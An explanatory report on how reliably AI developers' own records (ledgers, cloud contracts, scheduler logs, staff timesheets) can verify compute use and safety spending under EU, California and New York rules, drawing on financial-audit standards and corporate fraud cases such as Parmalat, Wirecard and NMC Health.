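# How reliable company-kept records are for verifying AI compute use and safety spending

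## Compute, safety spending and the records regulators rely on

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which regulators call frontier models. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have placed special duties on these developers, and they decide who is covered mainly by how much computing went into a model. Advocates of stricter rules have proposed also tracking how much a developer spends on making its models safe. Both figures come from company-kept records, meaning the ledgers, contracts, invoices, staff time records and computer logs that the developer itself creates and controls. How much an outsider can learn from these records depends on what they contain, who writes them and what the law requires the company to do with them.

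### What compute and safety spending are

Compute is the processing that AI chips do, and engineers count it in two units. A chip-hour is one AI chip available or in use for one hour, so 1,000 chips in a data centre for a day amount to 24,000 chip-hours even if half of them sit idle. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and measures work done rather than time. Converting chip-hours to FLOP requires knowing the chip's top speed and the utilisation, which is the share of that speed the job reached.

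In an example from the European Commission (2025), a language model took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia H100s. The Commission assumes that the chips ran at half their top speed and calculates that training used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, reaching the European legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take about 5.7 million chip-hours, or about 24 days on 10,000 chips. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, which would take the same 10,000 chips about eight months.

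Training builds or changes a model by running large amounts of text or other data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Inference is running the model, for instance to answer a customer's question. The same chips can do either, and inference can also be part of training, since a developer may run one model for weeks to produce training data for another.

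The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists practical reasons why compute appeals to regulators. Frontier models need it, and the amount used to train them has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. It sits in large physical clusters that are hard to hide, and it can be counted, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. The Board says a verifier could check the amount of compute, and its split between training and inference, today or in the near future. It also warns that self-reporting by developers does not replace outside verification.

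Safety spending is the money, staff time or compute that a firm says it uses to reduce the risks of its AI systems. The firm chooses what to count, and there is no natural unit like the FLOP. Safety spending also overlaps with compute use. A chip-hour used to test a model for dangerous abilities is part of the firm's compute, and the firm may also count it as safety spending.

### Who writes the records, and who sees them

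Four kinds of record carry most of the relevant information.

| Record | What it holds | Who writes it | Who outside the company normally sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ledger | Every transaction in money, sorted into accounts | Finance staff, with accounting software | The financial auditor; tax authorities on request |
| Cloud and chip contracts, with their invoices | Capacity bought or rented, price, dates | The company and its supplier | The supplier, which keeps its own copy; the financial auditor, often for a sample |
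| Job-scheduler logs | Which job ran on which chips, from when to when, under whose account | Software that the company's engineers run | Ordinarily nobody |
| Staff time records | Hours worked, by person and project | Employees, with their managers' approval | A tax authority or funder, where a credit or grant depends on the hours |

The log of the job scheduler, the program that assigns chips to waiting jobs, comes closest to a direct record of compute use, but each job's name is whatever an engineer typed. Accountants have long experience auditing the general ledger, but it records amounts of money, and the rent on a cluster is the same whether the chips are used that month to train a new model or to answer customers. Finding out what the company used its compute for therefore requires matching the ledger to the log, and the company keeps both records.

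Unlike the other records, contracts and invoices involve a second party. If a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider holds the same contract and usually its own usage data for billing, so an auditor could in principle compare the two sides. A developer that owns its data centre buys chips and electricity from suppliers, but no supplier bills it for chip-hours. Staff time records tend to be the weakest of the four. Many salaried researchers don't fill in timesheets, and a company that reports how many people work on safety may be counting the members of a team, regardless of what they worked on that month.

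### The European Union: an estimate that the developer makes

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", roughly the models as capable as the most advanced ones. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, regulators presume that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

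According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider (under the Act, the company that puts a model on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* adds that the duty applies from the planning stage, since developers allocate compute for a large training run before they start it. The notice must include the compute estimate and the method used to produce it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The provider may also use the notice to argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. Providers must also keep technical documentation that covers computational resources and energy consumption, but they give it to the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission,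 only on request.

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) lets providers estimate compute by any method, as long as the result is, in their "best judgement", accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must document their assumptions and uncertainties. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP is below the threshold of 10^25, but if the true total is 30% higher, it is 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Any reported figure from about 7.7 × 10^24 up to the threshold could likewise be for a model that should have triggered a notice.

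The counting rules matter as much as the margin. As a general rule providers should include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 pieces of private training material and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Several activities stay out of the total:

- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave);
- exploratory research, and experiments in generating training material whose results the developer discards;
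- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score another model's answers;
- the training of the parent model in distillation, where a new model learns from an older one.

Each exclusion has a reason, but together they make the total depend on how the company labels its compute use in its own log. An hour on 10,000 chips counts if the company logs it as fine-tuning (later training that adapts a model) but not if it logs it as an evaluation.

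Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had powers to check the estimate. It can request information, evaluate models itself, demand measures up to a recall from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The power to request information is the most useful for checking compute, but the answers still come from company-kept records. The Commission has indicated that companies outside its code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, may face more such requests.

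### California and New York: a threshold without a figure to file

California's SB 53, already in force, applies to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun training one and intends to use that much. The total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes, according to the full text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Stricter duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

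Whether the law covers a developer thus depends on how much compute it uses, but no developer has to report that amount. The transparency report that must accompany a new model includes details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments, publish a safety framework, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. None of these documents has to include a compute total or a spending figure. Each developer determines for itself whether it has passed 10^26, and files nothing if it concludes that it has not.

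The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. A wrong compute figure would count as the last of these only if it made a statement about risk misleading, and the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

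*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to disclose evidence and empowering government bodies to verify their claims. Those bodies have little to verify on compute yet, because they receive no figures. The legislature seems to have recognized this problem. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, taking into account how far parties other than the developer could verify that a model is covered.

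New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same date. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text from the New York State Senate uses California's 10^26 threshold and revenue test. It adds a disclosure statement, which large developers must file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and renew every two years. The statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, but the list doesn't include compute or safety spending. The office may prescribe additional contents and consider further reporting duties, so it could ask for a compute figure without a new law.

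According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, an earlier version of the bill would have covered only models that passed two thresholds, 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs. An auditor would have looked for the cost in the ledger and invoices, which outsiders already examine. The final text uses only the operation count, and the evidence for that count is mainly in logs that outsiders seldom see.

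### No legal minimum for safety spending

None of these laws sets a minimum for the money, staff or compute a developer devotes to safety. Fixed minimum shares have only been proposed. The EU's code of practice comes closest to imposing a duty. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide from the AI evaluation organisation METR, summarises the code as saying that teams evaluating a model for systemic risk should have adequate compute, staff and engineering resources, and that companies should resource their risk management teams appropriately. The code recommends that evaluators get at least twenty business days with a model before release, but it gives no figures for resources.

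SB 53 does require a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so a developer that included a spending figure would risk a fine for missing it. This gives cautious legal departments a reason to leave such figures out. Most claims about safety spending therefore remain voluntary statements that use no statutory definition and that companies don't have to repeat on any official form.

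### Accuracy, completeness and classification

Asking whether a company's records are reliable combines three questions, and an expenses claim helps to separate them. Suppose an employee returns from a work trip and must account for everything she charged to the company's card. She files a claim with ten lines.

An expense claim is *accurate* if everything it records happened, in the amount recorded. If an employee enters €60 for a taxi that cost €40, her manager can find the error by starting from that line and asking for the receipt.

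*Completeness* means that the claim includes everything it should. If she also bought a €200 jacket with the card and left it out, all ten lines may still match their receipts exactly. The manager can't find the omission by checking those lines. He needs the card statement from the bank, which she did not write.

*Classification* means that each item has the right label. Suppose an employee records a €90 dinner with an old friend as a client meal. The dinner took place and the amount matches the bank statement, but neither the statement nor the receipt shows whether the guest was a client. The manager has to find out who was at the dinner, and the firm needs a rule on what counts as a client.

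Inaccurate, incomplete and misclassified records can all produce similar errors in a compute estimate. Suppose training a model really used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU threshold of 10^25. If the developer inaccurately records 40% utilisation when the chips reached 45%, the estimate falls to about 0.98 × 10^25. If the records are incomplete because they omit a rented cluster that did 0.2 × 10^25 of the work, the estimate falls to 0.9 × 10^25. If the developer misclassifies 0.15 × 10^25 used to generate training material as evaluation, the estimate is 0.95 × 10^25. All three estimates are below the threshold and within 30% of the true figure. A provider that deliberately lowered the figure could not honestly call it its best judgement, but the size of the error alone would not show that it was deliberate.

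The likely flaw in the records also depends on whether the company benefits from a high or low total. A company near a compute threshold benefits from a low total, so an outsider has most reason to worry about chips and jobs missing from the records. For safety spending, the company benefits from a high total, so the main concerns are inflated hours and work too readily classified as safety.

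## What an audit of a company's books can detect

In an audit, an outside accountant examines a company's accounts and signs an opinion on whether they are fair. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of companies listed in the United States and inspects the firms that perform them. Auditors of unlisted US companies follow separate standards based on much the same principles. Nobody has comparable experience of auditing compute or safety spending, so financial audits are the best available guide to what such an audit could find.

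The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence, divides the claims that managers make in their accounts into five groups. Existence and valuation cover roughly what accuracy means here. Completeness is a group of its own, and classification falls under "presentation and disclosure". The remaining group concerns whether the company holds the rights to the assets and owes the debts it reports. A test that works well for one kind of claim can be useless for another, and this is especially true of sampling, the most familiar audit test.

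### Why sampling cannot show that a ledger is complete

A large company's ledger can hold millions of entries, so auditors usually check a sample of them. The case against relying on this to find omissions takes four steps:

1. An auditor who samples the ledger can draw only items that the ledger contains.
2. An item that the company left out is not in the ledger.
3. No sample from the ledger can therefore include the omitted item, however large the sample is.
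4. To find the omission, the auditor needs a source in which the missing item would appear.

The PCAOB's auditing standard on sampling, *AS 2315*, rules out sampling recorded items as a way to detect omitted ones. Its example of a badly chosen test is asking the customers listed in the ledger to confirm what they owe. Their answers can't reveal a debt that the company never recorded, even if the auditor writes to every customer on the list.

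Sampling a ledger can reveal false entries but not missing ones. If a share *p* of the entries in a large ledger is false and the auditor draws *n* at random, the chance of drawing at least one false entry is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 10% of the entries are false, for example, the chance that 29 draws all land on genuine entries is 0.9^29, or about 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of drawing at least one false entry.

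| What is wrong with the ledger | Chance that 29 random draws include a bad item | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of entries are false | 95% | 29 |
| 5% of entries are false | 77% | 59 |
| 1% of entries are false | 25% | 299 |
| 0.1% of entries are false | 3% | 2,995 |
| All entries are true, but some items are missing | 0% | No number is enough |

The table overstates the chance of detection by assuming that the auditor recognises every false entry drawn. A good forgery may pass, and under AS 1105 auditors are not expected to be experts in authenticating documents. The table also understates the chance of finding a single enormous false entry. Auditors often examine every item above a certain amount and sample only the rest, which gives them a much better chance of finding such an entry than random draws would, though it does not help with the case in the last row.

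### Vouching and tracing

*Vouching* is one of two ways auditors check records against their sources. The auditor starts from an entry in the ledger and looks for the evidence behind it, to test whether the entry is accurate. For example, if an AI developer has recorded $4 million for renting a cluster in March, the auditor asks for the contract and the invoice.

In *tracing*, the auditor tests completeness by starting from the source and looking for the entry. She might take the cloud provider's list of everything it rented to the developer that year and check that each item appears in the ledger. The PCAOB's sampling standard gives two similar examples. Auditors can start from payments a company made after year-end to find unrecorded purchases, or from shipping documents to find unrecorded sales.

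Tracing invoices to the ledger can reveal missing entries only if the set of invoices is complete. If the developer supplies the invoices, it can remove one as easily as it can leave an entry out of the ledger. AS 1105 requires auditors who use information produced by the company to test its accuracy and completeness, or the company's controls over them. For accounting years that begin on or after 15 December 2025, a further requirement covers electronic documents that the company received from outsiders and gives to its auditor (PCAOB 2025). The auditor must find out how the company received and stored these documents, and test either the documents for changes or the controls meant to prevent changes. The newer requirement makes it harder to use an altered invoice, but it won't necessarily reveal one that the company withheld.

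The safest source for tracing is external evidence, which someone outside the audited firm produces and the auditor obtains without going through the firm. A list sent directly by the cloud provider would qualify, but the auditor has to know that the provider exists.

### The auditor's reply, tested on a secret guarantee

A competent audit checks more than a sample of entries from the ledger. Most transactions involve money and other people, so a company that omits one usually leaves evidence of it elsewhere, and auditors have several procedures for finding that evidence.

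Secret guarantees are hard for these procedures to detect. Suppose a bank lends $500 million to a firm that builds data centres, and the finance chief of an AI developer signs a letter promising that the developer will repay the loan if the builder cannot. The developer pays and receives nothing, and the finance chief never shows the letter to the accounting staff. The guarantee is an off-ledger obligation, a debt or commitment that binds a company but is missing from the accounts it shows its auditor.

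Auditors usually look for missing debts through a search for unrecorded liabilities. After the accounting year ends, they examine the payments the company makes over the following weeks. If it pays in January for chips that arrived in December, it already owed the money at the end of the year, and the December accounts should include the debt. Varsity Tutors' *CPA Quiz*, practice material for the US accounting exam, lists two more places to look: delivery records with no matching invoice, and suppliers' own statements of account. The search works well for ordinary bills, which fall due within weeks, but it misses the guarantee because the developer pays nothing unless the builder defaults, perhaps years later.

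Double-entry bookkeeping makes it harder to hide a loan. Bookkeepers record each transaction in at least two places, and the two sides must balance. If the developer borrows $50 million, its cash and its debts both rise by $50 million. If it leaves out the debt, it must account for the cash some other way. If it leaves out the cash too, its ledger disagrees with the bank's figure. If it records the money as sales, the ledger contains a false entry, which the auditor may find by sampling entries and vouching them. To avoid both problems, the developer would have to hide the entire bank account and everything it pays from it.

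The guarantee brings in no cash, so the ledger balances even if the company leaves it out. A developer can also get compute without paying, for instance if an investor lends it a cluster.

*Confirmation* means asking an outside party directly. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, in force for accounting years ending on or after 15 June 2025, the auditor chooses what to confirm, sends the request and receives the reply, so the company has little chance to intercept or alter it. A request can state an amount and ask whether it is right, or leave the amount blank for the outside party to fill in. Blank requests can produce better evidence but may bring fewer replies. Confirmation can reveal omissions as well as errors, since a supplier may report a bill, or a bank a loan, that the company never recorded.

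Of all these procedures, confirmation has the best chance of exposing the guarantee, because the bank has a copy of the letter. But the auditor has to write to that bank and ask about guarantees. For cash, auditors must either get confirmation from the bank or look directly at the bank's data. For a company's other dealings with the same bank, including guarantees, under the standard they only "should consider" asking, depending on the risks they have identified. In the example, the lender is the builder's bank, so if the developer has no account there, its auditor has no obvious reason to write to it. Auditors should also consider confirming the terms of unusual transactions that carry a significant risk, including undisclosed side agreements, but only where they have reason to believe that such agreements exist.

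Under the PCAOB's *AS 2505*, auditors also write to the company's lawyers about litigation, claims and assessments, such as a tax authority's demand for more money. Lawyers owe their clients confidentiality, so they limit what they tell auditors. Under an American Bar Association (ABA) policy summarised by the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary, US lawyers can tell auditors about lawsuits that are pending or openly threatened. They comment on a contractual obligation, or a possible claim that nobody has made yet, only if the client has specifically identified it and asked them to. *The ABA Statement on Audit Responses* (2020) adds that lawyers assess the likely outcome of a case only if an unfavourable result is "probable" or "remote". Their letters are therefore useful evidence about lawsuits, but the developer's lawyer would not mention the guarantee unless the developer asked, even if that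 lawyer had drafted it.

At the end of the audit, senior managers sign a letter stating that they have told the auditor about all the company's liabilities. A false statement can have serious legal consequences for the managers, which deters some from lying. But the letter comes from the same people whose claims the auditor is checking. Under AS 1105, asking company staff is never enough on its own to settle a significant claim in the accounts. In the example, the finance chief who signed the guarantee would also sign this letter.

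The procedures can detect most unrecorded bills and loans because these move money or involve someone the auditor already has reason to contact. The guarantee does neither, though the auditor could still find it in board minutes or hear about it from someone at the bank, the builder or the developer.

### Reasonable assurance and materiality

An auditor who misses a material misstatement may still have met the standards. The PCAOB's *AS 1000* requires auditors to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material misstatement, whether caused by error or fraud. It defines reasonable assurance as a high but not absolute level of assurance. Auditors reach it by gathering enough evidence to reduce audit risk, the risk of approving accounts that are materially wrong, to an "appropriately low level", which the standard doesn't express as a percentage. The standard also requires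 auditors to assume neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest.

Some auditors emphasise the limits of this duty when they discuss fraud. Paul Munter, then acting chief accountant of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), called this attitude "deeply concerning" in *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* (2022). He warned that auditors who start from the limits may be less sceptical and so less likely to detect fraud. The SEC regulates financial markets and oversees the PCAOB, but the statement gives the views of his office's staff rather than those of the Commission.

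A misstatement is material if it would matter to the people who rely on the accounts. US courts ask whether there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see the fact as significantly changing the total mix of information. For each account, auditors set the largest error they can accept, called the tolerable misstatement, and compare it with the error they project from a sample. If they check every twentieth item and find overstatements of $3,000, they multiply by 20 and project an overstatement of $60,000 for the whole account. In the PCAOB's example, the auditor of a $1 million account can tolerate an error of $50,000. A projected error of $10,000 is reassuring because the true error is unlikely to exceed that limit, but if the projection is just under $50,000, the true error could easily exceed it.

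The size of error that investors can tolerate may be far too large for an audit of compute. If renting a chip costs $2.50 an hour, the roughly 5.7 million chip-hours needed to reach the EU threshold cost about $14 million. For a developer with annual costs of $10 billion, that is 0.14% of the total, and a financial auditor could reasonably treat an error of that size as immaterial. But the same error could allow a model to escape the stricter duties. An audit of compute would therefore need its own limit on tolerable misstatement, set in FLOP or chip-hours and lower for models close to a threshold.

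Safety spending raises a similar problem. If a developer moves $10 million of ordinary research costs into a category called "safety", its total costs and profit stay the same. Investors have little reason to care, so an auditor who works for them has little incentive to check how the costs were labeled.

### Who finds fraud

Studies of actual frauds suggest that auditors find only a small part of them. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the latest in a regular series from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people cheated the organisation they worked for. Examiners investigated and closed the cases between January 2024 and September 2025, according to the accounting firm PBMares (2026). A tip exposed the fraud in 43% of cases, and more than half of the tips came from employees, as Folsom Local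 News reports in *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). The typical fraud had gone on for 12 months. In an older edition of the study, external audits caught 3.0% of frauds, while 7.0% were discovered by accident, according to The American Genius.

These numbers make external auditors look worse than they are. The median loss in the 2026 study was $104,000, which would be immaterial in any large company's accounts, so auditors had no duty to look for most of these frauds. The study also includes only frauds that an examiner investigated, so it can't show how many went unnoticed.

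Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied much larger cases in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 and kept those against US companies with at least $750 million in assets. After removing dismissed suits, settlements below $3 million and other doubtful cases, they had 216 alleged frauds. For each one, they searched about 800 news articles to find out who had first exposed it. Employees had done so in 17% of cases, the media in 13%, industry regulators in 13%, auditors in 10% and the SEC in 7%.

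Dyck and colleagues attribute the employees' lead to better access to information. Employees often learn about a fraud through their normal work, while outsiders have to look for it. The same would apply to the secret guarantee, since an assistant who filed the letter would know more about it than the auditor.

Auditors' 10% share of detected cases is hard to interpret for two reasons. More than a third of the alleged violations consisted of failing to tell investors about some other breach of the law. The auction house Sotheby's, for example, had not told investors that its revenue depended on fixing prices with a competitor, which an auditor could hardly have found in the ledger. The study also can't include frauds that were prevented by the fear of an audit. But auditors seem able to do better when more is expected of them. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, new standards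 gave them more responsibility for finding fraud, and their share of detected cases rose from 6% to 24%.

Undetected fraud is harder to measure. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Enron's audit firm, Arthur Andersen, as a natural experiment. About a fifth of large US listed companies were Andersen clients in 2001. After the scandal, they had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old problems. Journalists and investors also searched these companies for fraud like Enron's.

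The calculation compares former Andersen clients with other companies. It assumes that both groups had committed fraud equally often before the scandal, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among the former Andersen clients. Suppose, using invented figures, that fraud was found at 3% of those clients and 1% of other companies. Under these assumptions, the true rate was 3% in both groups, so normal scrutiny caught only one fraud in three.

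With the real data, the best estimate of the detection rate was also about one in three (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). Dyck and colleagues divide the rate of detected fraud by this share to estimate that 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in an average year (interval 7% to 14%). The extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds, which would make the true detection rate lower. The rate would be higher if Andersen's clients were more prone to fraud than other companies, although earlier studies found no difference between Andersen's audits and those of its rivals. The data are about two decades old, and "fraud" here means alleged fraud because the cases settled out of court.

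The experiment also suggests that many undetected frauds leave evidence that an outsider could find. The Andersen clients' past conduct was the same, but new auditors and other outsiders had better reasons to examine it.

### How often auditors gather too little evidence

PCAOB inspections measure the quality of auditors' work rather than the number of frauds they find. Each year inspectors review a selection of audits at the largest firms. Part I.A of their reports covers audits in which the firm had not obtained enough appropriate evidence when it signed its opinion. This doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong, only that the auditor had too little basis for calling them right. The latest reports came out on 13 August 2026, and Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these deficiency rates:

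| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| The four firms above combined (the "Big Four") | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The 2025 figures come from inspections of 64 audits at each of the Big Four, 29 at BDO and 27 at Grant Thornton. Inspectors choose most of the audits they review because those audits seem risky, so the rates probably overstate how common such failures are across all audits. Auditors of brokerage firms do worse. According to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026), inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, down from more than 75% a year earlier.

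It is unclear how much of the Big Four's improvement is real. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), argues that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. It estimates a 1 in 14,000 probability that the fall from 20% to 8% was due to chance. The post suggests that inspectors may have become more lenient after the SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, but says this is speculation because the inspection process is confidential. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the profession, treats the decline as a sign of meaningful progress but cautions that inspection findings do not assess a firm comprehensively.

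At BDO and Grant Thornton, one of the two most common kinds of audit deficiency concerned the data and reports that auditors use in their tests. Much of this material comes from the company being audited. If the auditor doesn't check that a report is complete, tests based on it can miss whatever the company left out. An auditor of compute use would face the same problem with the scheduler log, which the developer's own software produces.

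## Liabilities that stayed off the books and escaped audit

The secret guarantee in the previous section was invented, but several large companies have hidden debts at least that large while auditors approved their accounts. Parmalat, Wirecard, NMC Health, First Brands, Enron and Lehman Brothers all collapsed. For most of the six, subsequent investigations by examiners, regulators and lawyers produced enough evidence to show which audit step went wrong.

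An off-ledger obligation like that guarantee has to be binding, so a plan to borrow doesn't qualify. A lease that accounting rules keep off the balance sheet doesn't qualify either if the company describes it in the notes to its accounts, because the auditor can read about it there.

Not all six cases fit this definition. The hidden loans at NMC Health come closest. Wirecard invented cash rather than hiding a loan, and Lehman's auditor knew about the transactions that made its debts look smaller. But in each case investors saw a company that seemed to owe less, or own more, than it really did. The liabilities got past the auditors by three routes:

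- Someone gave the auditor false evidence that appeared to come from an outside bank or trustee.
- The company left borrowing out of the records it gave the auditor.
- The company designed a transaction to fit an accounting rule, or to seem to fit it, and the auditor accepted the result.

### False evidence from outside: Parmalat and Wirecard

According to the SEC's *First Amended Complaint* against Parmalat, an Italian dairy group with 36,000 employees, the company reported debts of €6.4 billion at the end of September 2003 but owed at least €14.3 billion. Parmalat settled the case without admitting or denying the allegations (SEC, 2004), but the debt figures came from its own investigation after it collapsed. The complaint lists seven ways in which Parmalat removed debt from its accounts. Sorting them by type of error shows that little of this debt was simply missing.

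| What Parmalat did | Amount | Main type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded that a subsidiary had bought back the group's own debt, which it had not | €3.3 billion | Accuracy |
| Recorded debt as shareholders' money, using fictitious agreements | €1.0 billion | Classification |
| Sold unpaid customer invoices as if the buyer bore the risk of non-payment, when Parmalat still did | €0.5 billion | Classification |
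| Left out a put option, a contract under which another party could make Parmalat buy something at a set price | €0.4 billion | Completeness |
| Dropped a Brazilian subsidiary's debt when it sold the subsidiary, though Parmalat remained liable | €0.3 billion | Completeness |
| Labelled bank loans as loans between group companies, which cancel out in group accounts | €0.3 billion | Classification |
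| Recorded unpaid bills as paid | €0.2 billion | Accuracy |

The seven items add up to €6.0 billion of the €7.9 billion gap. False entries account for €3.5 billion and wrong labels for €1.8 billion, while only €0.7 billion was missing from the books. An auditor could therefore have found the largest hidden debt without searching for an unknown lender, by taking the ledger's entry for the buyback and asking for proof that someone had paid €3.3 billion and received the debt in return.

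Parmalat also invented assets. Its Cayman Islands subsidiary, Bonlat, claimed to hold €3.95 billion in cash and securities at Bank of America in New York. According to the SEC, Bonlat's auditor, Grant Thornton, certified its 2002 accounts based on a letter, supposedly from the bank, confirming the balance. The letter was forged, and The CFO's *Parmalat* reported that Italian prosecutors confirmed someone had used a scanner to make the bank documents.

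A second audit firm, Deloitte, was responsible for the whole group's accounts. Italian law required companies to change their auditor after nine years, so Deloitte had replaced Grant Thornton as main auditor in 1999, but Grant Thornton continued to audit Bonlat. Ferrarini and Giudici (2005), in *Financial Scandals and the Role of Private Enforcement*, report an allegation that two Grant Thornton partners proposed setting up Bonlat to hold the group's fictitious assets so that the new auditor would have no direct reason to examine them. The partners were awaiting trial when the paper came out. If the allegation is true, the letter didn't deceive Bonlat's own auditors, but it could still have deceived Deloitte. Ferrarini and Giudici say it seems clear that Deloitte never asked Grant Thornton how it had checked the account. A Milan court had ruled in 1999 that a main auditor must check the procedures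 of any other auditor whose work it uses.

Investors became suspicious before the auditors did. In December 2002 a Merrill Lynch analyst asked why Parmalat kept borrowing when its reported cash kept growing. The Italian markets regulator, Consob, began investigating the following year and pressed Deloitte, Parmalat's auditor. In November 2003 Deloitte refused to sign the half-year accounts, partly because it couldn't verify €500 million supposedly held in a Cayman Islands fund. In December Parmalat missed a €150 million bond payment, and the founder's son told a New York investment firm that most of the cash did not exist.

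At Consob's request, Grant Thornton then wrote to Bank of America, a letter it could have sent during any earlier audit. The bank replied that it had "no current account relationship" with Bonlat and that the confirmation was false, according to Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole*.

The bank's reply exposed the missing cash but could not have revealed what Parmalat owed to other lenders. To find that, an auditor would have needed a list of loans compiled by someone other than the company. Italy's central bank kept a partial one, a register of loans reported by banks. After the collapse, Consob said that access to this register would have given it essential information. The central bank's governor replied that the register was of limited use when much of a group's finance came from foreign lenders, and non-Italian groups had provided about 80% of Parmalat's bank finance.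 The register therefore covered too little of Parmalat's borrowing to show whether the company's ledger was complete.

Wirecard, a German payments company worth €24 billion at its peak in 2018, reported holding €1.9 billion that did not exist. It claimed the money was at two banks in the Philippines, in escrow accounts, which a trustee manages on behalf of others. In June 2020 both banks told Wirecard's auditor, EY, that they could not match the account numbers to any account, according to Philstar's *Crisis deepens at Wirecard as auditor says $2.1 billion missing* (2020). Wirecard filed for insolvency a week after announcing this. *Wirecard* reports that the head of the Philippine anti-money-laundering secretariat later told Wright that none of the money had ever entered the country's financial system.

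*EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (The Irish Times, 2023) reports that in 2016 EY questioned a reply from Citadelle, the trustee that supposedly held some of Wirecard's cash. Wirecard's head of accounting, Stephan von Erffa, answered that the reply covered only "direct cash" and that another department would surely send a second confirmation. Citadelle confirmed a balance of €150 million the same day, but it sent that email to Wirecard, the company EY was auditing.

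Part of this account comes from Oliver Bellenhaus, a former Wirecard manager, who testified at the criminal trial in Munich that he himself forged bank statements and confirmations from Citadelle in later years. Because he took part in the fraud, he may have had reasons to shift blame to others, though the Financial Times had seen von Erffa's email.

By 2020 others had noticed that the evidence was weak. Wirecard's supervisory board hired another audit firm, KPMG, to investigate after the Financial Times questioned the company's accounts. KPMG spent months trying to get original confirmations of the balances and failed. According to Silicon Canals, Wirecard's managers instead produced copies and scans that had passed through intermediaries. A cloud provider's usage statement would have the same weakness if an AI developer forwarded it to its auditor as a PDF.

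Germany's audit regulator, Apas, found that EY's audits of Wirecard had been grossly negligent. In 2023 it imposed a €500,000 penalty and banned EY from taking on new listed clients in Germany for two years, according to The Irish Times' *German watchdog finds EY's Wirecard audits grossly negligent* (2024). EY dropped its appeal the following year but said it disagreed with some of the findings.

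### Borrowing left out of the records: NMC Health and First Brands

NMC Health, a hospital operator in the United Arab Emirates listed on London's FTSE 100 share index, collapsed in 2020 after disclosing more than $4 billion of hidden debt. A few months earlier, the short-seller Muddy Waters had publicly questioned its accounts. EY had audited NMC's accounts from 2012 to 2018 and approved them without reservation. NMC's insolvency administrators sued EY for £1.94 billion, largely over undisclosed guarantees, according to The National (2026).

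NMC's administrators alleged that senior managers kept two sets of books and took on large undisclosed debts to fund deals that enriched insiders. The parent company often guaranteed these debts, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The hidden guarantees resemble the invented one in the previous section, but NMC's borrowing brought in real money, which then left the group through the insiders' deals. If the second set of books recorded the money coming in and going out, the set that the auditor saw could omit both and still balance.

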